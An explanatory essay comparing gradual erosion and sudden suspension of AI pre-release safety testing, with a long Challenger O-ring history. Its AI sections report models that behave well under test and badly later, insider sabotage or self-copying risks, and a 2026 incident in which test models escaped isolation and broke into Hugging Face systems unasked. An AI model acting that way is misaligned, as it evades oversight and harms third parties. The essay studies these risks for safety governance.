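# Normalization of deviance versus sudden emergency suspension of AI safety testing

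## What safety testing before release is, and two ways it can fail

Pre-release testing checks an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour before anyone puts it to use, inside or outside the company that built it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers test their frontier models (the most capable current models) and then decide whether to release them, hold them back or add protections first.

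Such testing can lapse in two ways. In a crisis, someone may decide to skip it. Or each release may be tested a little less than the one before, until the tests still take place but would no longer catch much. The gradual decline resembles what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, in which departures from a standard come to seem normal because no disaster follows. She drew the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. A safeguard against a sudden decision may do nothing against a gradual decline, so it matters which is more common.

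### What testers look for

Much of the testing looks for dangerous abilities, meaning harm the model could do, or help a person do, without safeguards. METR, a research organisation that examines models for such abilities, compared the published rules of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that those rules most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some companies also test whether a model can manipulate people on a large scale, copy itself from server to server, or deceive its developers about its aims.

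For biological weapons, testers may compare a model's answers with those of experts, or run an uplift trial, which measures how much the model helps novices. A low score is hard to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or instructions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a single round of such tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers who run out of time tend to underestimate a model, because they make fewer attempts to draw out its abilities.

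Testers also look at what the model does, as opposed to what it could do, including whether it lies, takes unauthorised actions or gets round the controls on it. They test its resistance to misuse by red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers and try to get forbidden help from the model. Red-teaming matters more as models become more capable, because a company may release a model with a dangerous ability if its safeguards hold. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, in September 2026, that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level of cybersecurity ability, which the company calls Critical. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for the model rather than shelving it.

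### Release gates and safety frameworks

Safety tests protect people only if someone acts on the results. A release gate is a rule that a company may not put a model to use until testers have completed specified tests and the people in charge have accepted the results. A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. The first such framework appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. Some of these frameworks contained no real gate. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve and for halting development in eight.

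Before a release, OpenAI, for example, runs a set of tests with threshold scores set in advance. If a model reaches a threshold, it may have entered a more dangerous tier. The company then considers other evidence, such as red-teaming by experts and tests by outside bodies, and an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model until it has added enough protection.

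The decisive step is judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes this judgement as holistic, based on all the available evidence. That is reasonable, since no single score settles whether a model is dangerous, but it means that a requirement can fail to stop a release even while it remains in place. Leaders may override it openly with a waiver, which is a recorded decision to proceed although the model does not meet the requirement. Or the people who judge what is acceptable may come to accept slightly more risk each time.

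### Who does the testing

The company's own staff do most of the testing. External testers such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute examine some models before release, but their position is weak. Safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run or on testers that companies pick, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on use, which limits how much they can do in the time they have.

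Access widened somewhat in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI took in staff from four outside organisations as "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that this fell well short of the employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Assessors from Apollo Research, for example, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture and will pay it at least $1 billion over five years. Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself wrote that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist.

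Governments also do some testing. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements that let it evaluate models before public release, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. In August the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities, which Stanciuc describes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). A month later the White House had still not published the scheme, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported.

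The European Union has required developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to run adversarial tests since August 2025. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California's law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies the power to check. So in the United States, the company that wants to release a model also writes most of the rules that could stop the release. It does so under production pressure, which means that schedule, budget or competition pushes it to spend less time on safety work.

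### Why a missed fault matters most in a misaligned model

Many faults are found after release and do limited harm. Users complain, and the company fixes the model. A dangerous ability that testers missed is worse, but a person still has to misuse it, and the company can watch for misuse and block the people responsible. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, can do harm without anyone misusing it. It can also behave well during testing and badly later, and Chan told Axios that models are getting better at recognising tests.

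AI models can also cause harm before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* pointed out in January 2025 that a misaligned model used inside a company could sabotage research there or copy itself out of the company's computers. Something similar happened in July 2026, as OpenAI describes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. During internal cybersecurity tests, its models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of their hacking ability.

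In response, developers have begun to move their required safety checks earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Pre-release testing here therefore includes tests done before a company's own staff start to use a model.

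Misalignment also weakens the evidence people usually use to judge whether their tests are good enough. If a car maker shortens its crash tests and its cars keep performing well on the road, that is some reason to think the shorter tests suffice. A year without incidents after a shortened test of an AI model is weaker evidence, because a model that misbehaves only when it has a good opportunity would also behave well until it got one.

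### The two patterns

Emergency suspension is an identifiable decision, justified by a crisis, to set testing aside for one or more releases. Gradual erosion happens when testing weakens in small steps across many releases, without any single decision to stop it.

| | Emergency suspension | Gradual erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A crisis, such as an attack or a war | Everyday production pressure |
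| Who decides | A person with the authority to waive the gate | Many people, each settling a small matter |
| Datable act | Yes, normally a waiver | None that stopped the testing |
| How long it lasts | Until the crisis ends | Indefinitely |
| What the next release is compared with | The full standard | The previous release |
| What participants believe they are doing | Making an exception for a good reason | Applying the rule sensibly |

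The last row is what outsiders most often get wrong about gradual erosion. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the process "does not require villains". They contrast it with the "amoral calculator", a manager who weighs the gain from breaking a safety rule against the danger and knowingly breaks it. People in a slow decline don't make this calculation because they don't think they are breaking any rule. An emergency suspension does involve knowingly departing from the rule, though the person responsible may be trying to prevent a greater harm.

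To see the difference, suppose a company tests every new model for eight weeks. During a large cyberattack, it has a new model that could help the defenders, and the chief executive releases it with no testing at all. The next model gets the full eight weeks again. The testing times in weeks are 8, 8, 0, 8, 8, so anyone who looks at them can identify the release that skipped testing.

Now suppose instead that there is no attack, and the company cuts testing by a fifth at every release. After *n* cuts, 8 × 0.8ⁿ weeks remain, so the series runs 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1, 3.3 and so on. Half the testing has gone after about three cuts. After ten, six days are left of the original fifty-six. Yet the cuts themselves get easier to defend as they go on: the first takes away eleven days, the tenth only a day and a half. A manager who compares each release with the last one never sees anything but a modest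 trim, and no model ever goes out untested. (How many dangerous models would get through in each case is a separate calculation, since the harm does not rise in step with the weeks lost.)

The number of weeks spent on testing is only a rough measure of whether the tests would catch a dangerous model. If better tools let testers do in four weeks what used to take eight, the testing has not eroded. Testing can also become less adequate while its length stays the same. A company could keep its eight weeks for years while its models came to work for longer stretches, with more memory and in larger groups, and the faults that arise under those conditions take longer to find. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum number of test days before internal use, and for this reason allows the minimum to rise from ten days to as many as ninety.

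### Mixed cases

Real institutions may combine the two patterns, for example by repeatedly renewing a waiver. The first time, everyone involved knows they are departing from an eight-week standard. By the fourth renewal, some of the staff have never seen a model go through the full tests, and the natural comparison is with the last waived release. Every renewal has a date and a signature, as in an emergency suspension, but the standard has drifted as it does in gradual erosion.

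A crisis may also speed up a decline that had already begun. Suppose a company has cut testing from eight weeks to five over a few releases, and then a rival releases a startling new model. The company rushes out a competing model after one week of testing, and gives later models two. People would probably remember the rushed release as the moment when testing failed, even though the company had already cut three weeks by then and never went back to even five.

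One existing rule is hard to classify as either normalization of deviance or emergency suspension. The Decoder reported that in April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk did not rise. The trigger is an outside event with a specific date, which suggests an emergency. But rivals release models frequently, and a company that used the clause often would be describing ordinary competition as a series of emergencies.

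Such cases are easiest to tell apart by what happens after the crisis. If testing returns to its earlier level, the crisis caused the lapse. If the reduced level becomes the starting point for the next release, gradual erosion is at least part of the cause, even if a dramatic event came first.

Emergency suspensions are easier to document than gradual erosion. A suspension usually produces a document with a name and a date on it, while erosion becomes visible only when someone compares many releases. Counting recorded waivers would therefore make sudden suspensions look more common than they are. However, gradual erosion is easy to allege of any company whose tests have got shorter, and hard to disprove. Famous accidents do not settle which pattern is more common, because investigators study the organisations that failed. Barkett and colleagues, who draw on three such disasters, accept that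 their cases show how gradual erosion works but not how often it ends in failure.

The question is which pattern fits the observed behavior of institutions, first in spaceflight, where investigators reconstructed the decisions almost hour by hour, and then in AI companies and governments up to December 2026. Evidence of emergency suspension must include the decision, the crisis that justified it and the testing it set aside. Evidence of gradual erosion must include a series of releases in which the tests became less able to catch a dangerous model, and some sign that people were judging each release against the previous one.

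## How each shuttle flight changed what counted as safe before Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had burned through a joint in the right-hand booster, one of the two solid-fuel rockets that helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the booster motors, had known since 1977 that these joints did not behave as designed. From November 1981 they also kept finding burned seals in boosters recovered from successful flights. They usually studied the damage, wrote it up and went on flying, and over time they became willing to accept more of it.

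### The joint and its two rings

Thiokol sent each motor to Florida by rail in segments, which crews stacked and joined at the launch site. A steel tongue on the rim of the upper segment slotted into a groove on the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, ran round the joint to seal it, and putty filled the gap between them and the burning fuel. At ignition, the pressure inside the motor was meant to push the putty outwards, squeeze the air behind it and force the first, or primary, ring tightly into place. If that ring failed, the secondary ring behind it was meant to seal the joint. Another pair of rings sealed the joint between the motor and its nozzle.

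The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings, so the original allowance for burning was zero. NASA's rules of June 1977 also required such systems to be fail-safe, meaning that the shuttle could still end its mission safely if one part failed. The secondary ring made the joint fail-safe. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, in *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986), concluded that when the rings began to burn, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

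### A cycle of five steps

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes this as a repeating cycle. Engineers see a sign of danger, and officials formally acknowledge it. Engineers then review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. When it returns safely, the damage they accepted becomes the standard for judging what they find next.

The first cycle began before any shuttle had flown. In September 1977 Thiokol pumped water into a motor case at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its engineers had predicted that pressure would tighten the joint. Instead the metal walls bent apart by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch and squeezed the rings less tightly. Thiokol replied that it had pressurised the same hardware twenty times and that the rings had leaked only in the last few.

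Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He and his superior, John Miller, sent memos in 1978 and 1979 warning of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo. Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol, mainly because complete motors had not leaked in test firings. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of the centre, includes the recollections of Ben Powers, another Marshall engineer. He says that after being turned down "over and over", he and his colleagues accepted that the joint would not change and did their best with it.

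In 1980 a review committee raised the matter again, asking NASA to fire motors at temperatures from 40 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit and to burst a case with one ring removed. NASA answered that the tests it had already done or scheduled were enough, and the committee agreed. Officials had now formally accepted a joint that opened under pressure, although it was designed to close.

### How NASA gave up the backup on paper

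NASA ranked components by what would happen if they failed. In November 1980 it rated the joint Criticality 1R, meaning that a complete failure could kill the crew but the joint had a backup. According to the document that recorded this rating, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the pressure passed about 40 per cent of its expected maximum. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall changed the rating to Criticality 1, meaning that the joint had no reliable backup.

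This put the joint in breach of the fail-safe rule, so NASA needed a waiver to keep flying. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, days before the next launch. Two NASA managers later said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, which Weeks denied. There was no crisis, and the waiver remained in force after the flight.

The new label seems to have changed very few minds. Weeks said that people in the programme considered the boosters "probably one of the least worrisome things we had". Managers believed that the secondary ring would fail to seal only in rare cases where the parts fitted together badly, and some papers still listed the joint as 1R five weeks after the accident. When the primary ring burned on later flights, officials cited the secondary ring as a reason not to worry, even though the new label meant that they should not rely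 on it.

### How zero damage became 90 thousandths of an inch

After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, a primary O-ring was found burned to a depth of 53 thousandths of an inch. No recovered booster ever showed deeper damage in a joint between segments. Engineers blamed a hole in the putty and expected that refrigerating the putty before assembly would prevent a recurrence. Marshall handled this first breach of the zero-damage requirement with hardly any formal decision, neither entering the damage in its problem-tracking system nor raising it at headquarters' review of the third flight.

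When rings burned again in February 1984, Thiokol and NASA went through every step of Vaughan's cycle in about two months. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall gave it a tracking number. Thiokol then calculated that a jet of hot gas could burn away at most 90 thousandths of an inch, and in a laboratory test a ring with 95 thousandths cut away had still held pressure. On 30 March headquarters approved the next flight, explicitly accepting that some erosion might occur. The shuttle flew on 6 April and landed safely.

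The margin between 90 and 95 is about five per cent. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall from November 1982, later described a much wider one to the commission. He said a ring could lose 125 thousandths and still seal, and compared this with the 53 thousandths lost in 1981, a margin of about two and a half times. But a margin over the worst damage seen so far is reassuring only if the next flight can't cause more damage.

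The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, thought officials were wrong to claim any safety margin. They had argued that one flight was safe because a ring on an earlier flight had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail, which they called a safety factor of three. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman compared this to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load the bridge was built to carry, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. He wrote that erosion "was a clue that something was wrong".

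Meanwhile, engineers had made the damage more common while trying to make the joint safer. They checked each joint by pumping gas between the two rings. A new putty introduced in 1983 could hold back low pressure by itself and hide a faulty ring, so they raised the test pressure from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then to 200. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and on launch day hot gas reached the rings through these holes. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then to 88. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall knew that the test could cause the holes, but according to *The Challenger Accident*, nobody did even a simple statistical analysis of pressure against damage. Having an explanation for the damage probably made it less frightening.

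### 1985: hot gas reaches the second ring

The launch of 24 January 1985 was the coldest so far, with the rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two joints between segments and left jet-black soot behind it, and for the first time a secondary ring showed the effects of heat. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely and that the same might happen on the next flight. It nevertheless judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable", arguing that the damage was within past experience and that the secondary ring had held. This was a failure of the primary seal under the original design, but only one step beyond the erosion that officials had accepted in 1984.

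The damage was worse on the flight of 29 April. When Thiokol took a nozzle joint apart in June, it found that the primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 171 thousandths of an inch. The secondary ring had eroded by 32 thousandths. Mulloy said that the supposed maximum of 90 thousandths applied only to a ring that had sealed. The astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the commission, asked why the analysis should be trusted for the joints between segments if it had failed for the nozzle joint.

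Mulloy answered that the crew had tested this joint at only 100 pounds per square inch, so the putty had masked a ring that was never capable of sealing, and that a test at 200 pounds would have caught it. His answer had some merit because it gave a specific cause and remedy, but it treated the result as a fault in one joint when it was also a failed prediction. At the headquarters review on 2 July, nobody pointed out that Thiokol's revised model by then put the maximum possible erosion at just 70 thousandths of an inch.

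A Thiokol computer model added to the confidence by predicting that a burn-through was improbable. The model was based on tests and earlier flights, none of which had ended in disaster. Feynman objected that its erosion formula was a curve fitted to scattered data, and that since some points were twice as high as the curve, erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising.

### The launch constraint and its six waivers

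Marshall responded to the April damage in July 1985 by imposing a launch constraint on the nozzle joint. Like a release gate, a constraint under Marshall's rules stopped a launch until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on that flight.

Mulloy imposed the constraint and had the authority to waive it. He waived it for every flight that followed, including six between 29 July 1985 and 12 January 1986. He told the commission that the constraint required him to "address" the damage before each flight, by presenting data on whether the latest observations were within "our experience base" and whether earlier tests still held. In practice, a rule for stopping launches had become a requirement to discuss the damage before each one. Every damaged flight also enlarged the experience base, so more damage could count as acceptable on the next flight.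 When a commissioner suggested to Mulloy that the criteria for flying had risen along with the damage, he agreed, at least for the case where the primary ring had failed. The constraint did not cover the joints between segments, one of which failed and destroyed *Challenger*.

In another chapter of its report, *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the commission found that neither Jesse Moore, who ran spaceflight at headquarters, nor Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, knew about the constraint or the six waivers when they reviewed *Challenger*'s flight.

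On 19 August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every past case of O-ring erosion. They called the lack of a good secondary seal between booster segments "most critical" and recommended speeding up work on a fix, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough that headquarters should have required a repair before the next launch.

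In December Thiokol asked to close the problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. Marshall's engineering director wanted long-open problems closed. Asked why Thiokol had made the request, its employee Brian Russell told the commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy called the entry a mistake and said it was why the constraint did not come up in *Challenger*'s review. He testified that he had waived the constraint for *Challenger* too, but the commission found no record of a seventh waiver.

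### Mixed, weak and routine signals

In *System Effects*, Vaughan tries to reconstruct how this history looked before the accident made it seem like a string of obvious warnings. The shuttle was reusable and came back from every mission with some damage, so finding a problem was normal. She distinguishes several ways a real danger sign can fail to alarm the people who see it.

A signal is mixed when a good flight follows a bad one. The boosters from the third flight came back with no ring damage, and so did those from October and November 1984, after three damaged flights earlier that year. Each clean flight suggested that the latest adjustment had worked. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, in Columbia Magazine, notes that engineers could not watch the rings in flight and could only examine them afterwards, decide what had gone wrong and fix it.

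A weak signal comes from circumstances so unusual that nobody expects them to recur. Engineers saw the cold launch of January 1985 this way. Vaughan told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board in 2003 that one engineer had compared the odds of another run of such cold Florida nights to those of a hundred-year storm two years in a row. Thiokol ran some tests of how rubber behaved in the cold but did not rush to collect more data.

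Signals become routine when they appear so often that people take them as evidence that the machine is working normally. Rings burned on seven of the nine flights in 1985, a rate that was shocking against a standard of zero but unremarkable compared with the year before. On 11 December Mulloy told headquarters that the latest flight had produced no anomalies, although the primary rings in both nozzle joints had burned. He later explained that erosion no longer counted as an anomaly because NASA had accepted the risk and expected erosion to happen.

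Feynman told the commission that flying with eroded rings was "a kind of Russian roulette". Vaughan objects that people who play Russian roulette know the risk they are taking, and she thinks the managers did not. The difference matters for prevention because deterrence can work only on people who know they are taking a risk.

The evidence favours Vaughan's account of most of the managers, who gave the same reasons in internal papers before the accident as they did under oath afterwards. Her account fits some of the engineers less well. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an O-ring expert at Thiokol, told the company's head of engineering in a memo that it had been a mistake to accept flying "without fear of failure", and that a joint failure could kill the crew. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors altogether, and told the commission that he had said so, but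 "not to the right people". Some people still saw the danger, but normalization had made it hard for them to get the launches stopped.

### The review that was meant to catch this

NASA had a procedure for challenging such judgements before every launch, called the Flight Readiness Review. Contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready, and project managers at the NASA centres examined the certificates. The case then went to the programme manager in Houston and, about two weeks before launch, to headquarters. Under NASA's manuals, reviewers were supposed to receive enough information to make an independent judgement. Vaughan describes the review as adversarial and open to all.

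The review failed because the people at the top got their information from the people whose work they were reviewing, a condition Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Each time Thiokol and Marshall judged the O-rings safe, they passed that conclusion up, and the next review started from it. Vaughan says the review "ratified" the pattern.

The cold launch of January 1985 shows how much top-level reviewers could miss. An 18-page analysis in the lower-level reviews identified low temperature as a factor. The version that reached headquarters on 21 February was a one-page chart that called the risk acceptable and left out temperature. It cited the spring 1984 review in which officials had first accepted erosion, so headquarters was in effect checking the new acceptance against an earlier one. Headquarters also had many other risks to consider. Vaughan told the Columbia board that at one point 978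 items were in the Criticality 1 category. According to *The Challenger Accident*, the top-level reviews had become short and ritualistic, and key officials often did not attend.

Feynman found the same weakness in the shuttle's main engines, which use a different technology from the boosters. He described a "gradually decreasing strictness" in their certification. The original rule seems to have been that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the operating time NASA wanted to certify. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, which removed the twofold margin. Officials defended the new limit by counting only a broken blade as a failure, and no blade had broken. Feynman allowed that this might be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough, but he doubted that anyone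 knew that they did.

### Normalization without rule-breaking

Vaughan uses "normalization of deviance" to describe how NASA's engineers and managers accepted departures from the joint's expected performance through the proper procedures, with tests, calculations and signatures. People often use the term to mean that staff get used to breaking the rules, but she told the Columbia board that NASA's staff "truly followed all the rules". Following the procedures even made things worse, because people who had completed every required step felt that they had done everything possible to make the flight safe. NASA did stop flying to repair problems that looked like clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine.

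Vaughan's claim is a little too strong. Marshall did not report launch constraints to the programme manager in Houston, as NASA required. Its failure to log the damage of 1981 was also inconsistent with how it handled other anomalies. One rule became looser in 1983, when Marshall no longer had to report problems with hardware that was entirely its own responsibility, although Criticality 1 items were supposed to be an exception.

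The effect of these lapses is unclear. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told the commission that if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup, he would have insisted on a design change. But headquarters approved the reclassification and the waiver in 1983, heard about the erosion in 1984 and received the full briefing in August 1985, and the shuttle kept flying. Better reporting would have given more people the chance to object, but they would have received the same assurance that the damage was within past experience.

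An inspector who checked Marshall only for compliance in the autumn of 1985 would have found a missing report to Houston. The larger problem would have been visible in the records but would have looked properly handled, with a constraint, a waiver for each flight from the man authorised to grant it, and an engineering argument for accepting the damage. To recognise it, the inspector would have had to go back to the original requirement, which allowed no burning at all. When Thiokol's engineers asked for a delay because of the cold, in a teleconference on the evening of 27 January 1986, they had to argue against years of accepted damage.

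## The night before Challenger: sudden override or established habit

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning was colder than for any earlier shuttle launch. That evening Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay, NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. Some investigators think managers overrode a safety warning at one identifiable moment. Others see the reversal as a continuation of the habit of accepting burned O-rings. Both sides rely on largely the same testimony and documents.

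### A limit of 53 degrees

NASA had called off a launch attempt at 12:36 that day because of crosswinds, the flight's fourth postponement. At about one o'clock Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster motor at Marshall, asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about the cold. The question reached Ebeling in Utah, who called the engineers together and then telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site. McDonald obtained a forecast of 22 degrees Fahrenheit at dawn and 26 at launch time. He told his colleagues in Utah that the engineers, not programme management, should make the decision.

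The main teleconference began at 8:45 in the evening and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly explained that sealing the joint depended on timing. For about the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, the second ring could probably still seal if the first one failed. After that the joint opened, and the second ring was unreliable. Cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease, so the first ring would move into place more slowly, perhaps too slowly. Boisjoly compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

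His main evidence was the cold launch of January 1985, when black grease covered 110 degrees of the circle between the rings in one joint and 80 degrees in another. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the rings colder than 53 degrees, their temperature on that flight. That was the coldest they had been at any launch, and nobody had worked out the temperature at which they would fail.

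### NASA's objections

Marshall's managers had some real arguments. Soot had also got past a ring on a flight in October 1985, at 75 degrees. Four motors fired on the ground at 47 to 52 degrees had shown no such leak, although technicians had packed the putty in those motors in a way they could not use on flight motors. A ring had sealed in two tests at 30 degrees, but in a test rig rather than a real joint. Boisjoly replied that the soot from October was lighter and covered less of the joint. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get data on cold rubber since October.

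George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature and that Thiokol was inventing one the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said a 53-degree limit might force the shuttle to wait until April.

Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, understood that the motor was qualified for use between 40 and 90 degrees. That range was a reason to doubt Thiokol's 53-degree limit, but it was at least as strong a reason not to launch at 26. McDonald told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he could see why NASA disputed the 53-degree limit but never understood how it could accept a launch below 40. Mulloy answered that the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant,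 which was 55. McDonald thought this reading "asinine", because such a mass of propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after hours of extreme cold.

### Thirty minutes off the line

Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programmes, first told NASA that he could not recommend a launch. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues in Utah, but they talked for thirty.

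Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, opened by saying they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each gave up when he felt nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth vice-president made the decision among themselves.

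Mason testified that he and the other managers accepted the engineers' point that a cold ring might move slowly, let gas past and burn. They decided the joint could tolerate this. In tests, rings had still sealed with 125 thousandths of an inch cut away, about three times the erosion on the cold flight of January 1985. If the first ring failed, they expected the second to hold. At eleven o'clock Kilminster read out this reasoning and recommended a launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

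Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about ice on the launch pad and the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention Thiokol's objections. At five in the morning they told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, about the objections, but he was outside the chain of launch decisions. Aldrich did not hear about the argument before the launch, nor did Moore, his superior at headquarters, or Gene Thomas, the launch director. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, said that if he had argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Mulloy answered that he had passed the matter up, since Reinartz had taken part in the teleconference and Lucas had heard about it in the morning. When the commission's chairman asked why he had not told Aldrich,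 Mulloy said that the issue had been resolved at his own level, where it belonged, and that the launch broke no criterion and needed no waiver.

### The case for an override

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position "at the urging of Marshall" and against its engineers' views, to please a major customer. Its best evidence is that the burden of proof was reversed. A contractor normally had to convince NASA that its hardware was ready to fly, but Boisjoly and McDonald both testified that this time Thiokol had to show that it was not ready. Lund agreed, and said he had realised this only several days later: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Feynman pointed out that such a proof was impossible, since five of the seals held even on Challenger's last flight.

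Some people at NASA noticed the change at the time. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history *Power to Explore*, quotes notes in which William Riehl, a materials engineer at Marshall, asked whether anyone had ever expected Marshall to want to fly when Thiokol didn't. Riehl wrote the notes before the accident, so they are better evidence than the testimony.

The managers also had motives to launch. NASA was trying to build up to 24 flights a year. Thiokol's contract was up for renewal, and on 26 December NASA had announced bidding rules for a second supplier of booster motors. *The Challenger Accident* says the commission overlooked this threat to Thiokol's monopoly.

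In the strongest version of this reading, the managers were "amoral calculators", a term Vaughan takes from Kagan and Scholz in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). On this account, NASA's managers knew the launch was dangerous, weighed the danger against a schedule that brought in income from satellite companies, and broke the rules on reporting safety concerns to their superiors. If so, heavier penalties should prevent a repeat.

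This version does not fit the facts well. Marshall had asked Thiokol about the cold, which would be odd if its managers were determined to launch whatever the danger. Hardy refused to launch if the contractor objected. Losing a shuttle would also harm everyone involved far more than a day's delay, including Thiokol, whose contract penalised a failed mission. A calculating manager would launch only if he already believed that disaster was very unlikely, and the theory does not explain why the managers believed that. A weaker version is more plausible, in which managers under pressure pushed until they got the answer they wanted.

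### Vaughan's reply

Vaughan started her research expecting to find misconduct. According to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Boisjoly was one of the people who taught her how the joint worked. She came to believe that the actions the commission had treated as violations were consistent with NASA's rules, and that the disaster was a mistake.

Vaughan argues that production pressure shaped what people did before they consciously weighed anything, and that it affected the engineers as well as the managers. Thiokol's engineers set themselves a deadline so that NASA could decide before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. To meet it, they divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA's managers then found errors in the charts that contradicted the engineers' argument. They were surprised by such weak analysis behind a recommendation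 not to launch, and they attacked it more harshly than usual.

Her account also helps explain why the burden of proof was reversed. Reviews at NASA were adversarial, so managers attacked whatever the contractor proposed. This favoured caution as long as contractors proposed launching. A recommendation not to launch was unprecedented, and the same habit now favoured launching. NASA had also certified the boosters as ready on 15 January, so anyone who wanted to stop had to overturn a decision already made. Marshall's managers said after the accident that they had needed hard data to abandon a rationale they had relied on since the second shuttle flight. Vaughan thinks managers should demand rigorous numbers when someone wants to launch, but should accept experts' judgement and observations as enough when those experts want to stop in unfamiliar conditions.

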